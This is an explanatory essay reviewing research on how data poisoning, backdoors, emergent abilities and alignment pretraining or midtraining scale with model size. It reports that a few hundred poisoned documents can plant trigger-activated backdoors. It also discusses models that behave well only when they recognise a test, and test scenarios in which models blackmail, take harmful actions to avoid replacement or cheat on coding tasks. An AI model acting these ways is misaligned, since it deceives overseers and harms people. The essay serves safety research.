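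Researchers usually report how much text they remove as a share of the corpus, but for some behaviours the number of documents matters more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In their main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

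Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter and 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents. At the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the total training text. They trained each combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models. At every size, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were not.

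The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked about equally well in both, even though the share was about 22 times smaller for the larger model.

This is a problem for developers who judge a filter by the percentage of harmful documents it removes. Suppose harmful documents make up a constant share of the web, 12 billion tokens contain 1,000 of them, and training on 100 or fewer has no effect.

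| Training tokens | Harmful documents | Left by a filter that catches 90% | Catch rate needed to leave only 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 260 billion | 21,667 | 2,167 | 99.5% |
| 15 trillion | 1,250,000 | 125,000 | 99.992% |

In the smallest run, the filter would seem to work perfectly. In the 260-billion-token run, it would still remove 90% of the documents but leave more than eight times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. The last row assumes that the same number of documents would be enough for a model far larger than any they tested.

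A small experiment could also miss the effect. If 12 billion tokens contained only 50 harmful documents, small models trained with and without them would show no difference. A run on 260 billion tokens from the same source would include about 1,080 such documents, more than enough to create a backdoor.

Souly and colleagues also found in two other settings that a backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German, and they fine-tuned assistants to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In the fine-tuning runs, increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But they didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the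 language-switching backdoor.

### When the share matters

Memorisation does depend on the text's share of the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without added book passages, biographies and test questions, some of them repeated up to 256 times. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. After the same number of repetitions, models trained on 500 billion tokens generally remembered the text less well than those trained on 100 billion. The larger models also needed fewer repetitions to memorise text than the smaller ones.

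The two studies may disagree because they trained different behaviours. Ordinary text hardly ever shows a model another way to respond to a rare trigger, whereas a biography has to compete with everything else the model could store. Memory of a biography can also fade gradually, but a model that already answers a trigger with gibberish can't respond much more strongly. A general expectation that AI systems are treacherous competes with a lot of other writing about AI, so its strength probably depends more on its share of the training data. A habit tied to one fictional AI's name might behave more like a backdoor.

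In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mix of web text and biographies of 320,000 invented people. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, a 70-million-parameter model memorized almost none of their facts, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. It began to memorize them when the share rose above about 30%.

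Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model stores whatever reduces its overall loss most, and when the biographies fall below a certain share of the training data, it uses its capacity for other data instead. A larger model has room for both, so with the share held fixed, accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then quickly rose above 60%. Removing the biographies would hardly change what the small model knows, but the larger one would lose a great deal of knowledge. The threshold share falls with model size along a power law, so experiments at several sizes could help predict where the effect begins.

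Harm to a model's general ability also seems to depend on the share of its training data that is corrupted. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) compared models trained on clean text with models trained on partly corrupted text, using the same architecture, amount of training and schedule. The increase in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on clean text was roughly proportional to a power of the corrupted share, and the fitted curve changed with model size. A filter could therefore restore most of a model's general performance while leaving enough poisoned documents to maintain a backdoor.

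Tests on base models alone can miss a trend with model size that appears after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often models preferred an answer that planted text favoured. With the share of planted text held fixed, the effect was about the same in base models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After the same instruction-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

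### Abilities that appear abruptly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and it appears suddenly beyond a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an influential objection by Schaeffer and colleagues that the sudden jump may come from how researchers measure the ability. Accuracy can jump while the probability of each correct token rises smoothly.

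This can distort the apparent effect of training data. Suppose blackmail takes ten steps, a model has to get every one right, and some text raises its success rate at each step by ten percentage points. In a small model, the rate per step rises from 50% to 60%, so the share of completed attempts rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. In a larger model, the rate per step rises from 85% to 95%, so the share of completed attempts rises from 20% to 60%. The text's effect on completed blackmail grows from half a point to 40 points, but scoring the individual steps would show the same ten-point effect at both sizes.

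Some jumps remain even with a better measure. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, note that by Schaeffer and colleagues' count, 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in a large benchmark remained emergent. Their own explanation is that whether a model of a given size learns a skill can depend on the training seed.

Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, using 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the proportion of successful runs rose fairly gradually. A researcher who trained only one seed per size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so they weren't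 caused by the choice of metric.

The same pattern appeared in language models. The researchers made 80 copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each to random values, and trained the copies on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached or exceeded the 25% expected from guessing. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, every copy learned the format. Most of the weights started the same in all 80 copies, so this is weaker evidence about full retraining.

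Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide that evidence on a smaller scale in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten separately trained seeds at each size. On a task that required repeating a sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million. Even among models of the same size, the skill appeared at very different points in training.

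The jump in ability came when the attention heads learned which earlier tokens to look at. When Baherwani and colleagues copied those attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version could do much of the task. They mostly used a single prompt for each task, so the exact timing matters less than the differences between seeds.

### Why an average can mislead

An average effect is hard to extend to larger models when the results from different seeds fall into two clusters. In this invented example, a model can blackmail someone only if it has learned to plan. Only some seeds of the small models learn to plan, but every seed of the large models does.

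| Condition | Small models that can plan | Blackmail rate among those | Average in small models | Average in large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the text | 50% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Without it, if the text teaches planning | 30% | 60% | 18% | 60% |
| Without it, if the text encourages blackmail | 50% | 36% | 18% | 36% |

Removing the text lowers the small models' average by 12 points in both cases. In the large models, it has no effect in one case and lowers the rate by 24 points in the other. You can tell the two cases apart from the small models' individual results, but not from their averages.

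The clusters also make the average very noisy. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting this 12-point difference 80% of the time would take roughly 70 to 90 runs per arm. Measuring the ability and the behaviour separately is more informative than training that many models to estimate an average.

### Planning and awareness of tests

The problem is worse when no small model has the necessary ability, as with a realistic blackmail scenario. Both arms will then score zero, but the text might still have a large effect on a model that can plan, just as Gu and colleagues' biographies affected only models large enough to store them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, so it would be rash to assume the effect starts at any particular size.

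Awareness of being tested adds another difficulty, because studies disagree about how it changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and concludes that this awareness scales predictably. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested that claim on 11 models and found no single law. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the internal signal of awareness did not rise steadily with size and was sometimes weaker in larger models. The earlier study had left out Qwen models because their patterns looked anomalous, which may have made its trend more regular, but that doesn't explain the result for Gemma 2.

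The later study also found that the internal signal didn't always match the models' behaviour. A small model may have an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use but behave the same way in both. So if some text strengthens this signal, that is weak evidence that the text makes a model behave differently in tests.

If a large model behaves well because it recognises a test, the effect of the text could look too small. Suppose that a model trained with the text blackmails people 40% of the time when it thinks the situation is real, and one trained without it does so 30% of the time. If both recognise the test and behave well 90% of the time, the measured rates are 4% and 3%, a difference of one percentage point instead of ten. An effect that grows as the scenarios become more realistic would be a warning sign that this is happening. Experiments on small models that can't recognise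 tests wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Planning runs that can reveal a change

A straight line fits the results from any two model sizes perfectly, so a researcher needs at least three sizes to check whether the line is wrong. Lourie and colleagues recommend fitting the trend to two well-separated sizes and checking its prediction at a third. In their experiments, fits to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters predicted the loss of a model about eight times larger, but independent fits disagreed badly at much larger sizes.

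Their method compares model designs trained on the same data. When the data changes, loss no longer reliably indicates ability, so for a with/without pair the researcher has to measure the behaviour itself at every size. The smaller sizes take little extra compute. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, a researcher who trains models at 1.6 billion parameters can add the same number of runs at both 100 million and 400 million for only about 7% more compute.

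To find out whether the count or the share matters, a researcher can keep the model size fixed and vary the two separately:

| Documents of interest | With 10 billion tokens of other text | With 100 billion tokens of other text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Run A | Run B |
| 10,000 | Run C | Run D |

If the count determines the effect, A should match B, and C should match D. If the share determines it, A should match D, and B should show a smaller effect than A. Each amount of other text also needs a control run without the documents, because longer training can change the behaviour by itself.

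The researcher should report every seed's result, along with a separate test of the ability that the behaviour requires. For blackmail, this could be a harmless office task with the same reading and planning. Comparing only the runs that pass can help explain an average, but the comparison is confounded if the text affects which runs pass. If all ten runs in an arm fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. When no run in either arm passes, the researcher should report that the models were too weak to measure the effect, not that the effect was zero.

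## Testing a small-scale result in a larger model: alignment pretraining

When small models are too weak for a test, researchers have to repeat the experiment in a stronger one. In January 2026, Tice and colleagues reported, from small models trained with and without text about AI, that such text affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI. Two months later, OpenAI tested part of this finding in a model similar to o4-mini, one of its commercial reasoning models, and found a much smaller effect. The two experiments differ in several ways besides model size, so the comparison doesn't establish that the effect fades in larger models.

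### Four small models

Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text without most of the material about AI. Their blocklist flagged general discussion of AI and hostile mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. They replaced the flagged documents, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining documents, with repeated documents from the rest of the corpus.

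Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice, and it behaves well in one model's set and badly in the other's. The documents include news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots.

The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each describes a situation, such as designing one's own successor, and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, Tice and colleagues generated thousands of synthetic documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which come from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

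| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents worked just as well on the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Still, both sets have the same format and cover similar subjects. The misaligned documents raised the rate by six points on the matched questions and not at all on the others. Each condition had only one model, so the six points could easily be variation between training runs. The published one- or two-point error bars cover only variation across eight versions of the prompt (four wordings, each with the options in both orders).

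Only the filtered model tests the effect of existing text about AI, and its filter removed friendly robots as well as treacherous ones.

Tice and colleagues also added fiction to the midtraining of a filtered model. They used public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of Huckleberry Finn with a steadfast AI companion. This worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices, possibly because most of a novel's text is about other things. Another possible reason is that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't generalize from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision. Kutasov and colleagues did reduce blackmail with stories, but in much more capable models. If the second explanation is right, experiments on small models underestimate the effect of fiction on large ones.

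### After post-training, and with late insertion

All the models then went through the same post-training. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer on the matched questions, after post-training and without a system prompt.

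| Synthetic documents | When added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered text | | 45% | 35% |
| None, filtered text | | 31% | 31% |
| Misaligned AIs | Throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned AIs | Midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misaligned AIs | Last billion tokens | 74% | 46% |
| Aligned AIs | Throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Aligned AIs | Midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
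| Aligned AIs | Last billion tokens | 1% | 15% |

Post-training shrank the effect of filtering from 14 points to 4, which is too small to distinguish from noise with one seed. But when the prompt began by telling the model it was an AI assistant, the gap was 10 points. A researcher who tested only one of these prompts could have reported that the effect nearly vanished or that most of it survived, depending on the prompt.

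Whether the misaligned documents reduced or increased misalignment depended on when the model was trained on them. The finished model was eight points less misaligned than the unfiltered one when the documents were spread throughout training, but about ten points more misaligned when they were added late. The decrease is a reversal like the one with toxic text from 4chan.

The late versions had a larger effect before post-training, even though they received only 500 million tokens of synthetic text, about a tenth of the 5.5 billion the others received. The two late versions used the same amount of synthetic text, but it made up about 1% of midtraining in one and half of the final billion tokens in the other, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of timing either.

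The aligned documents may also have made the models slightly less capable. The post-trained model that received them throughout averaged 45% on seven general benchmarks, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model, and scored 55% rather than 66% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. This difference in scores seems unlikely to explain a misalignment rate of 13% instead of 35%, but a comparison at equal capability would settle the question.

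### OpenAI's test

For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak and colleagues started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy only on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another only on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this step.

OpenAI then trained all three copies to reason, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. It left out safety training so that this wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents. The finished models scored about equally on science and programming tests, so differences in general ability are unlikely to explain the results.

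As expected, the model with aligned documents did best on Tice and colleagues' questions, followed by the untouched model and then the one with misaligned documents. The differences were smaller than in the small models, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

OpenAI also ran seven chat tests, including tests of deception in realistic conversations, blackmail, and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of them. The model trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, but the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both matched or beat the untouched model on every chat test.

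The agentic tests gave models a chance to break rules secretly or to cheat on impossible coding tasks. Results varied across tests, and the three models' averages did not differ significantly. Each condition had only one training run, so a modest effect is still possible.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made alignment more salient, which helped the models learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. The documents might instead have taught the models to recognise tests. It is also possible that any extra training on synthetic text would have helped. The comparison can't rule this out, because the third model received no such training. Training a fourth copy on 340 million tokens of synthetic articles about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would have tested this.

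### Why size alone can't explain the difference

The two experiments differ in at least four ways besides the model.

| | Tice and colleagues, main runs | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Throughout pretraining and midtraining | After pretraining |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens, mixed with ordinary text | 340 million tokens, unmixed |
| Post-training | Imitation and preference training, with safety examples | Imitation and reinforcement learning on reasoning, without safety training |
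| Tests | Two-option questions, plus personality questions | The same two-option questions, plus chat and agentic tests |

How to interpret the result depends mostly on which tests each group used. On the one alignment test that both groups used, the effect had the same direction. The disappointing results came from chat and agentic tests that were never run on the small models. Those models might have shown no effect there either, in which case the larger model did not lose an effect that the small ones had.

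Even at 6.9 billion parameters, the effect didn't reach far beyond questions like those in the documents. Tice and colleagues gave the models a personality test and found that post-training removed most of the differences between them. The aligned documents also didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning.

The smaller differences on the shared questions are also hard to interpret because all of OpenAI's models chose the aligned action much more often to begin with. In the small models, aligned documents in the last billion tokens cut the rate of misaligned choices after post-training from 35% to 15%, which divides the odds by three. If the same documents divided the odds by three in a model that started at 10%, its rate would fall to 3.6%. The drop would be about 6 percentage points instead of 20, though the effect is arguably the same. Researchers checking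 a result in a larger model should decide beforehand whether to compare percentage points or odds.

OpenAI also tested only the added documents. Nobody has trained a model like o4-mini without ordinary text about AI, so the drop from 45% to 31% remains untested in a larger model.

Tice's organisation, Geodesic Research, accepted much of this in June 2026. It wrote that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through production post-training. Geodesic now sees long reinforcement learning as a likely source of misalignment and asks how well earlier training can prepare a model to withstand that process. It is also moving from full pretraining runs to midtraining large open models, mainly one with 120 billion parameters that it considers roughly as capable as o4-mini.

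AI companies told Geodesic that midtraining is easier to add to their pipelines, so using it makes sense for a group that wants developers to adopt its methods. But midtraining can't show where a model's original tendencies came from.

### Runs that would separate the causes

To find out why the effect was weaker, a researcher would change one thing at a time. The first step doesn't need a large model, because Tice and colleagues released their base models. Another group could give those models reasoning training without safety examples, then ask the original questions again. If the effect disappeared, post-training would be enough to explain the weaker result.

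The next step is to midtrain a larger model on half synthetic documents and half ordinary text, exactly as Tice and colleagues did in their last billion tokens, and then repeat both kinds of post-training. Each model size needs three versions, one trained on aligned documents, one on misaligned documents, and one on synthetic documents about something unrelated. The invented results below show how many percentage points lower the misalignment rate is with the aligned documents than with the unrelated ones.

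| Model | Preference training with safety examples | Reasoning training without them |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters | 20 points | 6 points |
| Larger model | 18 points | 5 points |

Comparing the two published studies is like comparing only the top left and bottom right cells. The effect drops by 15 points between them, and a reader might attribute the drop to size. In the full table, size accounts for one or two of those points and post-training for 13 or 14. If the top row had been 20 and 19 and the bottom row 6 and 5, size would have accounted for most of the drop.

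With three seeds per version, this takes 18 midtraining runs and 36 post-training runs. If results vary by 3 points between seeds, the difference between two cells is accurate to about ±7 points, enough to detect the 14-point change here but not a 5-point change.

The midtraining takes little compute. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 36 H100-hours at the efficiency of the original runs, compared with 20,000 for the model's full training. Geodesic's 120-billion-parameter model uses only 12 billion parameters per token, so it would need about 63 H100-hours at the same efficiency, though models of this type often run less efficiently. The reasoning training would probably use most of the compute.

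Researchers should run every model, including the small ones, on every test it can handle. If the aligned documents already have no effect on simple chat tests at 6.9 billion parameters, a null result on those tests in the larger model can't be attributed to its size.

The effect of when synthetic documents are added is harder to separate from the effect of how many tokens they contain in a large model, because adding documents from the start means pretraining the model again. Small models are better for this test. One run could have 500 million synthetic tokens spread throughout training, and another could have the same 500 million at the end. Comparing the first run with a third that has 5 billion tokens spread throughout would show the effect of token count.

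### An experiment that varied size and post-training

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) came closest to this design in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, but they tested a different behaviour. Their models assign ships' crews to trading runs in an invented world. One set of midtraining documents describes AI dispatchers that follow a charter for sharing work fairly, and another describes dispatchers that maximise profit. They trained control models on the same amount of unrelated text.

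The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit point to the same crew. These examples teach the task without showing whether the charter or profit is the reason for the choice. The researchers then tested the models on decisions in which the two conflict. The table shows how often the models chose the crew the charter pointed to.

| Model | Midtraining tokens | Unrelated text | Charter documents | Charter documents, then 2% of examples favouring profit |
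|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 50 million | 9% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 50 million | 22% | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 190 million | 43% | 75% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion | 190 million | 37% | 90% | 13% |

A researcher who had stopped at 4 billion parameters would have concluded that the documents do nothing, but they had a large effect in models with 12 billion parameters or more. The effect appeared with larger models, which is the opposite of what one might infer from OpenAI's result.

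The last column is more worrying for developers. Replacing just 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favour profit almost eliminated the effect at every model size that had shown it. A group that found this at 12 billion parameters would have been right to expect it at 110 billion.

The effect of the charter documents also depended on the kind of post-training. In a 26-billion-parameter model, Baines and colleagues replaced fine-tuning on example decisions with reinforcement learning on the same task, without letting the model reason first. With this training, the documents raised the charter rate by about 8 points over the control, much less than after fine-tuning. When the model did reason, it sometimes quoted the charter but still picked the cheapest crew.

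The choice of test also mattered. The 110-billion-parameter model given the 164 conflicting examples could still recall the charter's rules, and its answers in conversation endorsed rule-following about as often as before. The change appeared only in the dispatch task. A two-option question about what an AI should do may resemble the conversation more than the task.

Most cells in this experiment have one seed, but the control models give a rough estimate of the noise. At 27 billion parameters, four controls trained on different amounts of unrelated text chose the charter's crew between 26% and 43% of the time, with a standard deviation of nearly 8 points. The fine-tuning deliberately leaves the motive open, so these models may vary more than most. But if Tice and colleagues' models varied as much, two single runs could differ by about 21 points by chance. That would cast doubt on their 14-point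 effect of filtering, but not on the 36-point effect of the aligned documents.

### Whether other documents generalise further

OpenAI tested one kind of document, and other kinds have done better on agentic tests. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss a model spec, a statement of how the developer wants the model to behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations in which the assistant follows the spec.

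In a simple demonstration, the fine-tuning conversations only expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One 8-billion-parameter model had been trained on text saying that these preferences reflect a liking for affordable things, and another on text saying that they reflect a liking for American things. After identical fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

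In the more relevant test, 32-billion-parameter models managed a company's email. The emails indicated that the models might be replaced, and the models could do harm to prevent it.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before either step | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

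These are averages over four seeds, and neither the documents nor the conversations alone had nearly as large an effect. So midtraining can change agentic behaviour in models much larger than 6.9 billion parameters. But the spec was written with this problem in mind and explains at length why an AI shouldn't fear being shut down. The models generalised from documents and conversations to actions, but not from one subject to another.

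The advantage may also disappear with heavy post-training. After training on up to 80,000 example conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions were close to zero, so a harder test might still have shown a difference.

Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence on reinforcement learning. They trained a Claude Haiku-class model, Haiku being Anthropic's smallest line, on documents about how Claude should behave, then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The advantage from the documents lasted throughout the reinforcement learning. They say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, so either the documents or the reward could explain why the two companies got different results. Swapping the documents between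 the two pipelines would show which.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether OpenAI might have added its documents too late. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents. In each comment, an assistant reflects on the text in the first person, following a written constitution. One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another only in its final stage. The comments and all other text that counted towards the loss were the same for both models, so this is a much cleaner test of timing than Tice and colleagues' late insertions.

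After identical post-training, the researchers gave the models moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments and measured how often each model preferred a risky, misaligned option. Training on the comments early instead of late lowered this rate by about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. Late training worked as well as early training, or slightly better, for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

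If that trend continued, experiments on small models would underestimate the value of early training, and OpenAI's late insertion would have missed most of that value. But two points can't establish a trend, and the larger model also trained on nearly three times as many tokens per parameter, so longer training could account for some of the growth. Each condition had only one seed. The gain on the dilemmas also depended on post-training conversations written in the same style as the comments, and Minder and colleagues have not yet tested whether it persists after reinforcement learning.

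Results don't always agree this well across neighbouring model sizes. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught models in midtraining that unsafe behaviour belongs only in a context marked by a special token, then fine-tuned them on harmful advice in that context. When the token was absent, a 120-billion-parameter model with this midtraining gave harmful advice much less often than one without it. The benefit did not appear reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that the training settings suited only the middle size. A null result in a larger model should therefore count against a small-scale finding only after a search for good settings at the larger size, covering at least the learning rate and the number of documents.
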